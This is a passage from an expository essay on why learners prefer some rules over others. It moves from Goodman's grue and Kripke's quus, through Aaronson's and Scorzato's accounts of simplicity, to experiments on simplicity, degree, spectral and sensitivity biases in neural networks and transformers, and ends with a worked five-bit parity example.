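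Aaronson then considers how description length grows with the size of the problem. Let n be the number of bits in an input, and let κ_L(n) be the number of bits that a language L needs to describe any hypothesis in the class H for inputs of that size. For every L, κ_L(n) is at least log₂|H|. If L lacks a word for green, each mention of green needs a paraphrase, which might make κ_L(n) ten times larger. If L lets us define green once and reuse the word, the definition adds only a constant number of bits. Neither case turns polynomial growth into exponential growth. Aaronson concludes that grue is a "small-n effect", which matters less as learning problems become more complicated.

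Languages that differ in what they can express, and not just in vocabulary, are an exception. If one language allows expressions to be nested only two deep and another allows any depth, some hypotheses may be exponentially longer in the restricted language. Aaronson compares this to someone who has never learned about differential equations and so could use Newton's mechanics only through a huge table of precomputed solutions, which would look no simpler than the ancient theory of planetary epicycles.

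Aaronson's argument shows that the guarantee of generalization to the same distribution holds whatever vocabulary we use, but it gives no reason to prefer plus to quus. Suppose the inputs are pairs of whole numbers from 0 to 2^20 − 1. For each N from 1 to 2^20, let the class contain the rule that adds two numbers if both are less than N and answers 5 otherwise. Quus is the rule with N = 57, and plus is the rule with N = 2^20. For ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the formula gives 1,686 examples. If they all use numbers below 57, the guarantee holds for new examples drawn the same way, but the training examples eliminate at most 56 of the 1,048,576 rules, leaving quus, plus and every rule between them.

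Aaronson says the most serious drawback of this theory is its assumption that training and test cases come from the same distribution. The assumption fits a student who prepares for an exam by solving last year's problems, but not a scientist who predicts phenomena of a new kind. Aaronson also accepts that the choice between green and grue could affect a prediction about emeralds. He says some concepts go "against the grain of the world", like a programming language that has no multiplication but has a built-in function for 17x − y − x² + 2xy. He treats why the world has this grain as a question about the world, one that we can't answer by analyzing language.

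### What we can measure directly

Scorzato thinks Kolmogorov complexity fails as a standard for scientific theories because it depends on the language, and one can choose a language to get any ranking. For example, we could combine all of a theory's equations into a single new symbol, Ξ, and write the theory as Ξ = 0. Every theory can be reduced to one very short equation this way.

Scorzato addresses this by restricting the languages according to what can be measured. A theory has to list the quantities it treats as directly measurable, along with their precision. A single direct measurement gives a central value and a convex range of error, meaning that the range contains every point between any two of its points. For example, one thermometer reading can be 20 ± 1 °C but not "either 20 ± 1 °C or 30 ± 1 °C".

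Suppose someone measures the colour of a newly found green emerald at about time t, with a clock that may be off by a second. In terms of green and blue, the result is a single patch covering a small range of wavelengths and times. In terms of grue and bleen, the patch splits in two, because the emerald is grue if the true time is just before t and bleen if it is just after. A defender of grue could enlarge the range of error to cover the gap, which loses precision, or shrink it, which claims more precision than the instruments have. The remaining option is to postulate a device that measures grue directly, which makes the theory longer because it still needs ordinary colours to describe the many things that stay green.

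Scorzato defines the epistemic complexity of a theory M as

C(M) = min length[P(M′)], taken over all M′ equivalent to M,

where P(M′) stands for the assumptions of the version M′. Two versions are equivalent if they are logically equivalent and also predict the same measurements with the same precision. The minimum covers every language, so it does not depend on the one we start with. The version Ξ = 0 does not generally count, because we can't usually measure Ξ directly with a convex range of error.

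A more practical obstacle to odd concepts is that using them can require extra data. Scorzato uses a joke conspiracy theory that the German city of Bielefeld does not exist and everyone who claims to have lived there is lying. Let "Ξ-people" mean everyone except those supposed residents. "Ξ-people rarely lie" is then as short as "people rarely lie". But to use the new concept throughout science without losing accuracy, every survey would have to ask whether the respondents had lived in Bielefeld. Similarly, nobody can tell after t whether an emerald is grue unless someone recorded when it was first examined.

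This gives green an advantage that does not come from its history in our language. The proposal assumes that shorter theories are preferable, and Scorzato defends that assumption only by arguing that it reproduces the choices on which scientists agree. Scorzato does not argue that those choices will succeed in future, on the grounds that doing so would mean trying to solve David Hume's problem of justifying induction at all. So even if the proposal is right, it explains only why scientists predict that the next emerald will be green, and does not explain why that prediction will be correct.

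The argument also seems weaker against quus. Grue causes problems when we are unsure whether an emerald belongs before or after t, either because clocks are imprecise or because nobody kept a record. But someone who reads the numbers 68 and 57 knows exactly which side of the break those numbers fall on. Scorzato extends convexity to discrete quantities, but an exact reading has no range of error for the break to split.

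### Features that people do not perceive

Goodman, Quine and Scorzato all favour predicates that people use, perceive or can measure. A neural network has no written vocabulary, so we have to infer its "language" from what it learns, and that language may be quite unlike ours. Buckner argues that networks may predict successfully from features that people can't recognize.

The evidence comes from adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to fool a network. In a well-known case, a faint pattern of pixels, invisible to people, made a network classify a photograph of a panda as a gibbon with 99.3% confidence. Ilyas and colleagues (2019) showed that networks use features that people can't recognize but that carry real information about what is in a photograph, whereas researchers had at first suspected that the networks had memorized noise in their training data. The team trained new networks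 only on adversarial images, and these classified ordinary photographs well. When the team removed these features from the training images, the resulting networks were harder to fool but less accurate.

Such features are not natural in Quine's sense, but Buckner points out that they might still be projectible. Quine thought that a mature science would replace our inborn sense of similarity with the predicates of its most successful theories. Buckner speculates that the protein-folding system AlphaFold already relies on features like this, which are complex patterns spread across a whole protein chain. In its first competition, AlphaFold beat the best analytical models on 40 of 43 test proteins.

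Buckner also raises the main objection, that a useful feature may be an artifact, something the processing method adds to the data. A lens flare reveals where the light source is, but it is a product of the camera. Similarly, when we approximate a sudden jump in a signal by adding up smooth waves, the sum overshoots near the jump, and adding more waves narrows the overshoot without removing it. This overshoot, called the Gibbs phenomenon, shows where the jump is but gives the wrong value for the signal there. We can't tell whether a feature is an artifact from its predictive success alone, or from the fact that people don't see it, since some birds have a fourth type of colour receptor and see real contrasts in plumage that are invisible to most people.

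Buckner proposes finding out which design choices produce which features, and checking whether a feature reappears in networks of different designs. Adversarial images often fool several different networks in the same way, which suggests that the features they exploit are not quirks of one design. But networks trained on similar photographs could all learn the same shortcut, so finding a feature in several of them does not show that it will keep working on hard cases.

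Buckner's other test is to intervene. On one cycling route in Germany, sunlight flickering through the trees regularly gave Buckner a migraine aura, a jagged pattern across the field of vision. The aura was a perfect sign of being in that forest on a sunny day, but medication that stopped the aura would not have changed the forest. An intervention can reveal more than further predictions from the same source because it can separate features that always occur together in the training data.

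## Random networks on seven-bit functions

Researchers can measure which functions a neural network is most likely to compute before training. They repeatedly give it random weights and record which function it computes each time. Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis did this in *Deep Learning Generalizes Because the Parameter-Function Map Is Biased Towards Simple Functions* (2018), using a network small enough that they could identify each function exactly.

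The network takes seven bits as input, passes them through two hidden layers of 40 units each, and outputs a single bit. Its hidden units are ReLUs, which leave a positive number unchanged and turn a negative one into 0. There are 128 possible inputs, so a function is a list of 128 output bits. There are 2^128 such functions, about 3 × 10^38, and the network can compute almost all of them.

The parameter-function map takes each setting of a network's weights to the function the network computes. Many settings give the same function, and some functions have far more settings than others. Let P(f) be the share of random settings that give f. Although nobody chose P(f), it is a prior because it exists before training.

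If every function had an equal share, ten billion random networks would almost certainly compute ten billion different functions. Valle Pérez and colleagues drew up to that many and found some functions again and again. They ranked the functions from most to least common, and the frequencies closely followed a version of Zipf's law,

P(r) = 1 / (r ln 2^128) ≈ 1 / (89r),

where r is a function's rank. The formula has no adjustable parameters. It gives the most common function about 1.1% of all random networks, whereas an equal share would be 3 × 10^−39. Half of the total goes to the top 10^19 functions. That is a minute fraction of them all, but it is still far too many to list.

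Samples can confirm the law only for fairly common functions. The estimate that P(f) ranges over 39 orders of magnitude assumes that the law also holds for functions too rare to appear in ten billion draws.

### Lempel–Ziv complexity

To find out whether the common functions are simple, we need a measure of simplicity that a computer can calculate. Valle Pérez and colleagues mainly used Lempel–Ziv complexity, which comes from a method for compressing files. They wrote each function as a string of its answers, with the inputs in numerical order, and counted the "words" in the string. The algorithm reads from left to right and ends each word as soon as it is something that has not occurred earlier in the string. If the rest of the string only repeats earlier material, it counts as one last word. (The repeated stretch may overlap the material it copies.)

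The complexity of a string of n digits is log₂ n times the number of words, averaged over reading the string forwards and backwards. A string of all zeros or all ones gets just log₂ n. Functions of three bits give strings of eight digits, so log₂ n is 3:

| Function | Answers for 000, 001, …, 111 | Words | Complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0 | 00000000 | special case | 3 |
| The last bit | 01010101 | 0, 1, 010101 | 9 |
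| The middle bit | 00110011 | 0, 01, 10, 011 | 12 |
| "The number of ones is odd" | 01101001 | 0, 1, 10, 100, 1 | 15 |

Reading these strings backwards gives the same number of words. The middle bit scores higher than the last bit only because of the order in which we listed the inputs. Valle Pérez and colleagues consider this effect negligible when the order is simple. The odd-number rule can be written in only eight characters of Python, but it scores highest because the algorithm detects repeated stretches and cannot count.

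In a sample of 100 million networks, every high-probability function had low Lempel–Ziv complexity. Other complexity measures gave similar results, including the size of the smallest logical expression for the function and how often its output changes when one input bit flips. The measures correlate, but they differ on some functions.

### The simplicity-bias bound

Valle Pérez and colleagues explain this pattern with a bound that Dingle, Camargo and Louis had derived for a wide range of input-output maps:

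P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f) + b).

Here K(f) is the estimated complexity of f, and a and b are constants that depend on the map but not on f. If a = 1, the upper bound falls with complexity at the same rate as the simplicity prior 2^−K.

The bound comes from an argument about description length. One way to describe a function f is to describe the parameter-function map and then pick out f from the functions that the map produces. An efficient code gives short names to common functions, and needs about log₂(1/P(f)) bits to name f. The shortest description of f can't be much longer than this one, so

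K(f) ≤ log₂(1/P(f)) + constant,

which rearranges to P(f) ≤ 2^(−K(f) + constant). The constant covers the description of the map, and it is small for a neural network, because "fill in these weights and evaluate every input" is a short instruction. The factor a and the value of b also absorb the difference between true Kolmogorov complexity and a practical estimate such as Lempel–Ziv.

The bound only sets an upper limit on how common a function can be. A very common function must therefore be simple, but a simple function can still be rare. The bound also doesn't prove that a map is biased at all, so the bias had to be found by sampling. According to a further result, functions drawn at random usually lie fairly close to the limit on a logarithmic scale, but the rule a trainer wants may not be a typical draw.

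The argument also requires that many weight settings lead to each function, and that the map not mostly produce pseudorandom outputs such as the digits of π, which are simple to generate but which a compression algorithm would score as complex.

### Gradient descent as a Bayesian sampler

If we drew random weights until a network fit the training data, each function consistent with that data would turn up in proportion to P(f). These proportions match Bayes' rule for error-free labels, so the procedure is a Bayesian sampler. Real training uses stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which starts from random weights and repeatedly adjusts them to reduce the error on small batches of examples. P(f) is a good guide to what trained networks learn only if SGD picks functions in roughly the same proportions.

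Valle Pérez and colleagues made a first comparison between the probabilities from SGD and those from a Bayesian calculation on the seven-bit problem, using 118 of the 128 inputs for training. Plain SGD did not reach zero training error, so they used two variants. The two sets of probabilities agreed closely, with some scatter, but they agreed much less when the Bayesian calculation assumed a narrower spread of weights.

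Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, ran a much larger test, in which networks classified handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset as odd or even. They trained a network one million times on 10,000 images, starting from different random weights each time, and recorded each trained network's answers on the same 100 test images. Each set of 100 answers defined a function, so there were 2^100 possible functions, about 10^30. For the Bayesian comparison, they took a million samples from a Gaussian process, a mathematical model of infinitely wide random networks.

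Both methods put 90% of their probability on the same few tens of functions. The two samples shared 913 functions, which accounted for 97.70% of the SGD runs and 99.96% of the Bayesian samples. The average test error was 1.88% for SGD and 1.61% for the Bayesian samples. Mingard and colleagues found similar agreement for other versions of SGD, other network designs, and tasks such as classifying film reviews. They conclude that the parameter-function map is the main source of inductive bias and that the optimiser has a smaller effect.

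The agreement is impressive but less surprising than the figure of 10^30 makes it seem. Mingard and colleagues also found that errors on different images are roughly independent, so the chance of a particular set of mistakes is close to the product of the chances for each image. Most of the agreement therefore comes from the same images being difficult for both methods. The agreement was weaker for the neural tangent kernel, an idealised form of gradient descent for infinitely wide networks and infinitely small steps. The functions it found made up only 65.8% of what SGD found, and Mingard and colleagues suggest that step size may be the reason.

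### Weakening the preference for simple functions

These results show that networks favour simple functions and often generalize well, but some other property might explain the generalization. To test this, researchers need to change the preference for simple functions while keeping the rest of the network the same. This is difficult with ReLU networks, because P(f) hardly changes when the weights get larger. Doubling all the weights and biases of a ReLU layer doubles its outputs but doesn't change which units are on.

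In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) therefore replaced the ReLUs with tanh units, which squash any number into the range from −1 to 1. They drew the initial weights from a bell curve with standard deviation σ_w, which they varied from 1 to 8. With large weights, tanh units behave almost like switches, and a deep network enters a "chaotic" regime in which each layer pushes similar inputs further apart. Two strings that differ in one bit can then end up with unrelated outputs. The ten-layer network could still compute every seven-bit function, but its bias towards simple ones was weaker.

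Even at σ_w = 8, the simplest functions were about 10^25 times as likely as the average function. This sounds like a strong preference for simplicity, but complex functions are far more numerous. The number of functions with complexity K grows roughly as 2^K. If each has probability proportional to 2^(−αK), the chance of drawing any function of complexity K is proportional to

2^K × 2^(−αK) = 2^((1−α)K).

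At α = 1 the two effects cancel, and a random network is about equally likely to compute a function of any complexity. At α = 0.9, functions with a complexity of 128 bits are, as a group, about 7,000 times as likely as those with a complexity of 0 bits. Consistent with this, the measured distribution over complexity was nearly flat at σ_w = 1 and leaned heavily towards complex functions at σ_w = 8.

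Mingard and colleagues then trained both versions on 64 of the 128 inputs and tested them on the other 64, with 1,000 different starting points:

| Learner | Simple target | Very complex target | Function it usually found |
|---|---|---|---|
| tanh network, σ_w = 1 | low error | high error | simpler than the target |
| tanh network, σ_w = 8 | much higher error | high error | more complex than the target |
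| Random choice among consistent functions | chance | chance | complex |

The network with σ_w = 1 did well only because the target was simple, and its advantage shrank as the target became more complex. In another test, the team discarded every function above a chosen complexity limit. Error was lowest when the limit equalled the target's complexity. Raising the limit further hardly affected the network with σ_w = 1, because it rarely used the more complex functions this allowed.

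In larger networks, error on MNIST and on the photographs of CIFAR-10 also rose with σ_w and with the number of layers. The team could not calculate the full Bayesian prediction for these networks, so there is only indirect evidence that the same mechanism is at work. In an earlier version of the paper, *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?* (2023), Mingard, Rees and colleagues reported that they had been unable to strengthen the preference for simplicity much. The experiments therefore compare the usual preference with weaker ones, and don't show whether a stronger one would be better or worse.

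### Changing the activation function

A unit's activation function is the formula, such as ReLU or tanh, that turns its input into its output. In *Neural Redshift*, Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024) measured how the choice of activation function and other components affect the functions that random networks compute. They used compressibility and two measures based on how rapidly a function's output varies.

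ReLU networks computed simple functions at every depth and weight size tested. With tanh, sine or bell-shaped activations, the functions became much more complex as the weights or the number of layers grew. Residual connections, which let a signal bypass a layer, kept complexity low at any depth, and layer normalization, which rescales the signals within a layer, removed the effect of weight size. Width had no effect on complexity. The same changes had similar effects on the text produced by an untrained GPT-2, an early language model.

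Teney and colleagues showed that the preference for simplicity isn't inevitable by building a network that favors neither slow nor rapid variation. With random weights, its functions look like television static. It can be trained in the ordinary way but is useless in practice, so a useful network needs some preference.

A network's bias need not be toward simple functions. In one task, the network received several whole numbers from 0 to 15 and had to say whether the remainder of their sum after division by M was at most M/2. The smaller M is, the more often the answer flips as the sum grows. A ReLU network solved the task for M = 10, but for M = 7 and M = 4 it could fit all the training examples and still failed on new ones. Some networks with other activation functions solved all three versions once the researchers scaled up the inputs to the networks' units by the right amount.

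Teney, Jiang and colleagues later used an automated search to find the best activation function for each task (*Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, 2025). An inner loop trained a network with a fixed activation function, and an outer loop changed the shape of that function to improve accuracy on examples outside the training set. For image classification, a search that started from ReLU ended very close to GELU, a widely used smooth variant, and the gain over ReLU was small.

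On other tasks the gains were larger. When the network had to output a digit's value as a number instead of choosing among ten classes, the best activation functions were irregular and produced more complex functions. On 16 tabular datasets, standard networks generally did worse than decision trees, but learned activation functions closed the gap. On 22 arithmetic and similar tasks, networks using a single activation function learned from all the tasks averaged 61.5% accuracy, compared with 19.9% for ReLU.

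### From networks to nature

Mingard and colleagues end the 2025 paper by suggesting that networks' biases must reflect something deep about the structure of the natural world, because networks succeed on so many scientific problems. On this view, networks and nature share a measure of simplicity, and we could learn about nature by studying networks' biases.

The two groups mostly agree about the measurements, and both find that the preference weakens with tanh units and large weights. They disagree about whether it is inherent to neural networks. Teney and colleagues note that researchers found ReLUs and similar components by trial and error, largely on image tasks. That selection would help explain why these designs suit photographs. Success on tasks that played no part in the selection would be better evidence about nature, and some such evidence exists. Teney and colleagues accept that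 the preference for simplicity works well on average, but their results on tabular data and arithmetic show that the right amount of it varies from task to task.

Sterkenburg and colleagues argue that if the success of networks is our evidence that the world is simple, we can't use the world's simplicity to explain that success. They also suggest that some of the simplicity may come from people, who decide what to record, how to classify it and which records to put in a dataset.

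"Simplicity" is also too coarse a description of networks' biases. Teney and colleagues found that different activation functions produce visibly different patterns even at the same measured complexity. On SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers, networks with equally complex functions differed in accuracy. The evidence supports the narrower claim that common designs are biased toward functions that compress well, and that this helps on many of the tasks people have tried.

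### Random training inputs and withheld regions

In most of these experiments, the training and test inputs are drawn at random from the same set. This helps the learner in a way that training only on easy cases doesn't. Mingard and colleagues predict which functions a trained network will find by multiplying the prior by (1 − ε)^m, the chance that a function wrong on a fraction ε of inputs still fits m random examples. The same factor appears in the Occam bound. For a function that is wrong on 10% of inputs, this chance is about 1 in 850 when m is 64. Random examples therefore eliminate most functions that differ much from the target, and the prior is needed only to select among the rest.

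A seven-bit version of the earlier five-bit example gives no such help. The intended rule is again "the number of ones is odd", and the 64 training inputs are the easy strings, those with at most three ones. The shortcut "one or three bits are on" fits all of them but is wrong on 22 of the other 64 strings, those with five or seven ones. If we picked 64 training inputs at random, the chance of missing all 22, as this training set does, would be about 1 in 37 million.

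P(f) covers this case in principle, since it gives a probability to each complete function on all 128 inputs. But if both rules are too rare to appear in the sample, we can't estimate their relative odds by counting, and the bound gives only an upper limit on each rule's probability. The close match between SGD and Bayesian sampling on random test images also doesn't show that they would agree on a withheld region.

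Teney and colleagues ran some tests in which two features fitted the training labels equally well. In the 2025 experiment, each image combined a handwritten digit with a CIFAR-10 photograph, and either part was enough to predict the label. Two separate test sets each made a different part uninformative. A ReLU network relied entirely on the digits, and its accuracy was no better than chance (10%) when only the photographs were informative. Changing only the activation function could make the network rely more on the photographs, although its accuracy on them stayed below that of a network trained on photographs without a competing feature. With enough further training, the network came to rely mainly on the digits again. In the 2024 paper, networks biased towards low complexity also relied on a band of colour beside a digit and learned less about the digit's shape.

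*A too-good-to-be-true prior to reduce shortcut reliance* argues from cases like these that if a problem has resisted engineers for decades, a trivial solution that scores well on held-out data is probably using a shortcut, so a learner should distrust it. The paper proposes training a small network first and using it to detect such shortcuts. This approach reverses the usual advice for difficult problems, but it would also count against an intended rule that happened to be simple.

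## Hiding half of the inputs from a network

One way to see which rule a network tends to learn is to train it on every input in one region and none outside it. Its outputs on the hidden inputs then depend on its inductive bias. Abbe, Bengio and colleagues (2024) did this in *Generalization on the Unseen, Logic Reasoning and Degree Curriculum* with functions of up to a few dozen bits. Many of the networks they tried learned a function close to the lowest-degree polynomial that fitted the training data.

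### Degree

The degree of a function is defined using bits written as +1 (for 0) or −1 (for 1). The product x₁x₂ is then +1 if the two bits are equal and −1 if they differ. Every function of such bits can be written in exactly one way as a weighted sum of products of different variables. Powers never appear, because x² = 1. The degree is the number of variables in the longest product in this sum. For example, the majority vote of three bits is ½(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − x₁x₂x₃), which has degree 3.

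Several functions of the same degree can fit the training data, so Abbe and colleagues add up the squared coefficients of each function's highest-degree terms and prefer the function with the smaller total. If the totals are equal, they move down one degree and compare again. The function this selects is called the minimum-degree interpolator, and there is always exactly one.

Suppose the target is x₁x₂ and the training data include only inputs with x₁ = 1, which hides half of all inputs. The target equals x₂ on the training data, so the lowest-degree fit is x₂. This fit is wrong on all of the hidden inputs, because x₁ is −1 there and the right answer is −x₂.

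Now suppose that the training data omit only the inputs where both bits are −1. At least one of the bits is then always 1, so (1 − x₁)(1 − x₂) = 0, which rearranges to

x₁x₂ = x₁ + x₂ − 1.

The right side has degree 1 and fits all the training data. At (−1, −1) it gives −3, but the right answer is 1.

The lowest-degree fit can also be right on only some of the hidden inputs. If the target is the majority of three bits and the first two are never both −1 in training, the fit is ½(x₁ + x₂ + 2x₃ − x₁x₃ − x₂x₃). On the hidden inputs, where the majority is always −1, the fit equals 2x₃ − 1, which has the right sign when x₃ is −1 and the wrong sign when x₃ is 1.

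### Why low-degree terms are cheaper

Abbe and colleagues proved that this preference exists in some simple models. The main one is the random features model, a network with one hidden layer whose incoming weights are random and fixed, so training adjusts only the output weights. If the output weights start at zero, gradient descent finds the fit with the smallest sum of their squares.

With d input bits, a typical hidden unit contains each product of k bits with a squared coefficient of about d^−k. Products of many bits therefore have small coefficients, and the output weights must be large to amplify them. A term of degree k with coefficient c adds about c²d^k to the sum of squared weights.

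In the example with x₁ fixed at 1, consider the fits of the form (1 − α)x₂ + αx₁x₂. Ignoring constant factors, their cost is

(1 − α)²d + α²d²,

which is lowest at α = 1/(d + 1). With 15 bits, the correct term x₁x₂ gets only about a sixteenth of the total coefficient, and its share goes to zero as d grows.

The theorem assumes that the number of hidden units goes to infinity, that the target depends on a fixed number of bits while d grows, and that the activation function produces terms of every relevant degree strongly enough. ReLU doesn't fully meet this last condition. When both x₃x₄x₅ and x₀x₃x₄x₅ fit the data, a ReLU model gave the two terms equal coefficients.

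Abbe and colleagues also proved versions for two kinds of linear network trained on a linear target function with one input held constant. If the initial weights are small enough, the network learns the constant input's effect as a fixed offset, and its output barely depends on the input itself.

### Transformers

These proofs don't cover transformers, so Abbe and colleagues trained transformers on all the visible 15-bit inputs and calculated the coefficients of the learned functions. When the target was x₁x₂ and the inputs with x₁ = x₂ = −1 were hidden, the transformers learned a function very close to x₁ + x₂ − 1.

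Another target was the sum of all products of three neighbouring bits in a ring. Rotating the ring doesn't change this function, but it does change the lowest-degree fit, because the hidden region involved three particular bits. The transformers still learned the lowest-degree fit. When Abbe and colleagues added a penalty for changing the answer when the bits were shuffled, the average squared error fell from 8.14 to 0.95.

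The preference for low degree was weaker in ordinary multi-layer networks, which learned a mixture of the low-degree and high-degree terms. Large learning rates could increase the high-degree share. In transformers, the preference could disappear when there were no irrelevant bits. With x₁ fixed at 1 and only four input bits, a transformer almost recovered the true target x₁x₂x₃x₄, but adding a few irrelevant bits brought back the low-degree fit.

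Causal attention, which lets each position use information only from itself and earlier positions, produced further exceptions. When the target is the product of two bits and training fixes one of them at 1, a fit that gives the correct term a share α outputs (1 − 2α) times the other bit on the hidden inputs, which has the right sign only if α is above one half. In a causal transformer without position information, α averaged 0.55 when the target used the first two of sixteen bits and the first was fixed. When the second was fixed instead, α was about zero.

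*Making Transformers Logical* (Ma, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) reports the same failure in a newer test. Over five runs on a two-bit parity task, standard transformers scored 100% on visible inputs and 0% on hidden ones. Ma and colleagues then added an attention mask, an adjustable table that controls how strongly each position draws on each other position. When they set its starting values to pair the two relevant bits, accuracy on the hidden inputs rose to 100%. Accuracy stayed at 0% when they built the same pattern into the network's initial weights, which they attribute to training erasing the pattern. Architecture can therefore change which rule a transformer learns, but designing the mask requires knowing how the relevant inputs interact, which is part of the intended rule.

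Lintilhac (2026) proves in *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* that transformers can generalize well on low-degree targets, but the proof assumes an idealised learner that finds solutions that change little when the weights change slightly.

### Inputs that never vary in training

The example with x₁ fixed at 1 illustrates a general limit. *Low-Dimension-to-High-Dimension Generalization And Its Implications for Length Generalization* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) shows that if the target depends on a variable that was constant in training, the lowest-degree fit can't match the target once that variable changes. Replacing the variable with its constant value in any fit gives a function that still fits the training data and has a degree no higher than before, so the lowest-degree fit doesn't use the variable.

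This helps explain why learners often fail on longer problems than they were trained on. If every training sum has three digits, the later digits are always zero, and a learner may ignore them. Chen and colleagues suggest that even a few five-digit sums can prevent this, because the learner then has to use the later digits.

Another solution is to change the terms from which the network builds its functions. Chen and colleagues analysed a simplified attention model with one set of weights for each pair of positions. Weights for positions that were constant in training stayed at zero. In a second version, the weights depended only on the distance between two positions, so the model could apply what it learned on short inputs to later positions. Each version found the lowest-degree fit, with degree measured in the terms that version used. The second can handle longer inputs if the target follows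 the same pattern at every position and the training data cover all the distances that matter.

### Inputs with more than two values

Low degree is a less reliable guide when inputs can take more than two values. Pushkin, Berthier and Abbe (2024), in *On the Minimal Degree Bias in Generalization on the Unseen*, let each input be −1, 0 or 1. The target was again x₁x₂, and at least one of the two inputs was always 1 in training, so x₁ + x₂ − 1 was still the lowest-degree fit. A transformer instead came very close to

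½(x₁ + x₂ − x₁² + x₁x₂ − x₂² + x₁²x₂²),

which has degree 4. If we evaluate this polynomial on all nine pairs of inputs, it always gives the smaller of x₁ and x₂. That rule is short in words but has a high degree, and it is wrong on three of the four hidden pairs. So the transformer neither chose the lowest degree nor learned to multiply.

The result might depend on the training procedure. With a learning rate ten times smaller, the coefficients hadn't settled after six million steps, although they were also moving away from the lowest-degree fit. Pushkin and colleagues also trained for longer than Abbe and colleagues, who stopped once the error was low enough.

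The theory for random features carries over in two cases. The first is when the random weights are very small and the activation is a polynomial with no missing powers. The second is when the input values are complex numbers spaced evenly around a circle, the simplest example being +1 and −1. With larger weights and other input values, the preference can fail even for a constant target. One model trained to output 1 whenever x₁ = 1 learned roughly 0.4x₁ + 0.6 instead of the constant 1.

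### Low frequencies first

For functions of continuous inputs, frequency plays a role similar to degree. A high-frequency function rises and falls many times over a short distance, just as the value of a long product changes when we flip any of its bits. Neural networks tend to learn low frequencies before high ones, which is called spectral bias.

In *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks* (2018), Rahaman and colleagues trained networks on sums of waves with different frequencies. The networks fitted the lower frequencies first, even when the highest-frequency wave had ten times the amplitude of the lowest. Small changes to the weights also disrupted the high frequencies more than the low ones.

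*Spectral methods* (2026) describes an explanation based on the neural tangent kernel, the idealised form of gradient descent from the previous section. The kernel separates the target into patterns that the network learns at different speeds, and some architectures learn the low-frequency patterns faster.

Spectral bias affects the order in which a network learns frequencies, so it may still learn the high ones later if the data require them. But if low frequencies are enough to fit every easy case, the training error can reach zero before the network learns anything else, leaving little pressure to learn more.

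### Sensitivity

Sensitivity is another measure of simplicity for functions of bits. A function's sensitivity at an input is the number of bits that would each change the answer if flipped alone, and its average sensitivity is the mean over all inputs. *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers* (2026) gives parity ("the number of ones is odd") as the extreme case, because flipping any bit reverses the answer, so its average sensitivity on n bits is n, the maximum.

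Sensitivity is closely related to degree. If a function's outputs are +1 and −1, its squared coefficients add up to 1, and its average sensitivity equals the average degree of its terms, weighted by those squared coefficients.

*Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions* (Bhattamishra, Patel and colleagues, 2022) compares transformers with LSTMs, an older type of network that reads its input one symbol at a time. With random weights, the transformers tended to compute less sensitive functions than the LSTMs. The team then trained both types on sets of 1,000 random 40-bit strings with random labels. The learned functions became more sensitive during training, but when both networks fitted the data, the transformers' functions were less sensitive than the LSTMs'.

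The two architectures also succeeded on different tasks. LSTMs learned the parity of all 40 bits, while transformers struggled even to fit the training data. When the answer was the parity of four of the 40 bits, transformers generalized well and LSTMs memorized their training examples. Bhattamishra and colleagues caution that low sensitivity may not be the direct cause of the transformers' success. They also didn't find the same difference in final sensitivity on two sets of film reviews. Later work by Vasudeva and colleagues (2024) linked transformers' preference for low sensitivity to their robustness to errors in the input at test time.

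Peters, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Trapped by Simplicity*, tested whether this preference can make a transformer learn the wrong rule. They randomly flipped some bits in the training inputs but kept the original labels, then tested the networks on clean inputs. The best rule for predicting labels from corrupted inputs is usually less sensitive than the true rule, because it can't rely on the exact value of every bit. For parity and for majority votes among an odd number of bits, the two rules are identical, and transformers often learned the true rule despite the noise. They failed to learn the true rule for most random functions of five to eight bits.

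In one experiment, Peters and colleagues chose a target for which the true rule and a much less sensitive one predicted the noisy training labels almost equally well. The transformers learned the less sensitive rule. When the team changed the training objective to reward sensitivity, transformers could learn the true rule, but only with a narrow range of reward sizes. This is stronger evidence than comparing architectures, because changing the preference changed which rule the network learned. The reward didn't help when the less sensitive rule fitted the noisy data much better.

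Average sensitivity is a limited measure because it hides how sensitivity varies from string to string. *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* (Kövér, Butoi and colleagues, 2026) studied this variation and proved that for long enough inputs, a transformer with random weights almost surely computes a function with many low-sensitivity strings. This excludes both parity and the rule "repeat the first bit". The second rule has an average sensitivity of only 1, but no string has zero sensitivity, since flipping the first bit always changes the answer. The theorem applies to very long inputs, so it doesn't rule out learning these functions on short strings.

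*Noise Stability of Transformer Models* (2026) argues that average sensitivity is also hard to extend to functions with real-valued outputs and doesn't match the behaviour of language models, in which the first and last tokens consistently have the most influence.

### The five-bit strings again

We can now calculate what degree and sensitivity predict for the five-bit strings, where training covers only strings with at most two ones. A polynomial of degree 2 in five variables has 1 + 5 + 10 = 16 coefficients, and there are sixteen easy labels. Abbe and colleagues proved that in this kind of problem exactly one such polynomial fits. If k is the number of ones, it is

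k(2 − k).

For k from 0 to 5, this gives 0, 1, 0, −3, −8 and −15. Rounding each value to the nearer label, 0 or 1, turns the last three into 0, which gives the shortcut "exactly one bit is on".

To find the shortcut's average sensitivity, we add up its sensitivity over all 32 strings and divide by 32. The string with no ones has sensitivity 5, because turning on any bit changes the answer. The five strings with a single one also have sensitivity 5. The ten strings with two ones have sensitivity 2, and the sixteen hard strings have sensitivity 0. The total is 5 + 25 + 20 = 50, so the average is 50/32, or about 1.56. The table compares this with the other rules from earlier sections.

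| Rule | Average sensitivity | Degree before any rounding |
|---|---|---|
| "The number of ones is odd" (intended) | 5 | 5 |
| "Exactly one bit is on" (shortcut) | 1.56 | 5 |
| What the labeller would say | 3.44 | 5 |
| `sum(x)in(1,4)` | 3.13 | 4 |

Of the 65,536 consistent rules, the shortcut is the least sensitive and the intended rule is the most sensitive. Every consistent rule other than the shortcut gives 1 to at least one hard string. If we change that string's ones to zeros one at a time until only two ones are left, the rule's answer has to change to 0 at some step, which adds sensitivity that the shortcut doesn't have.

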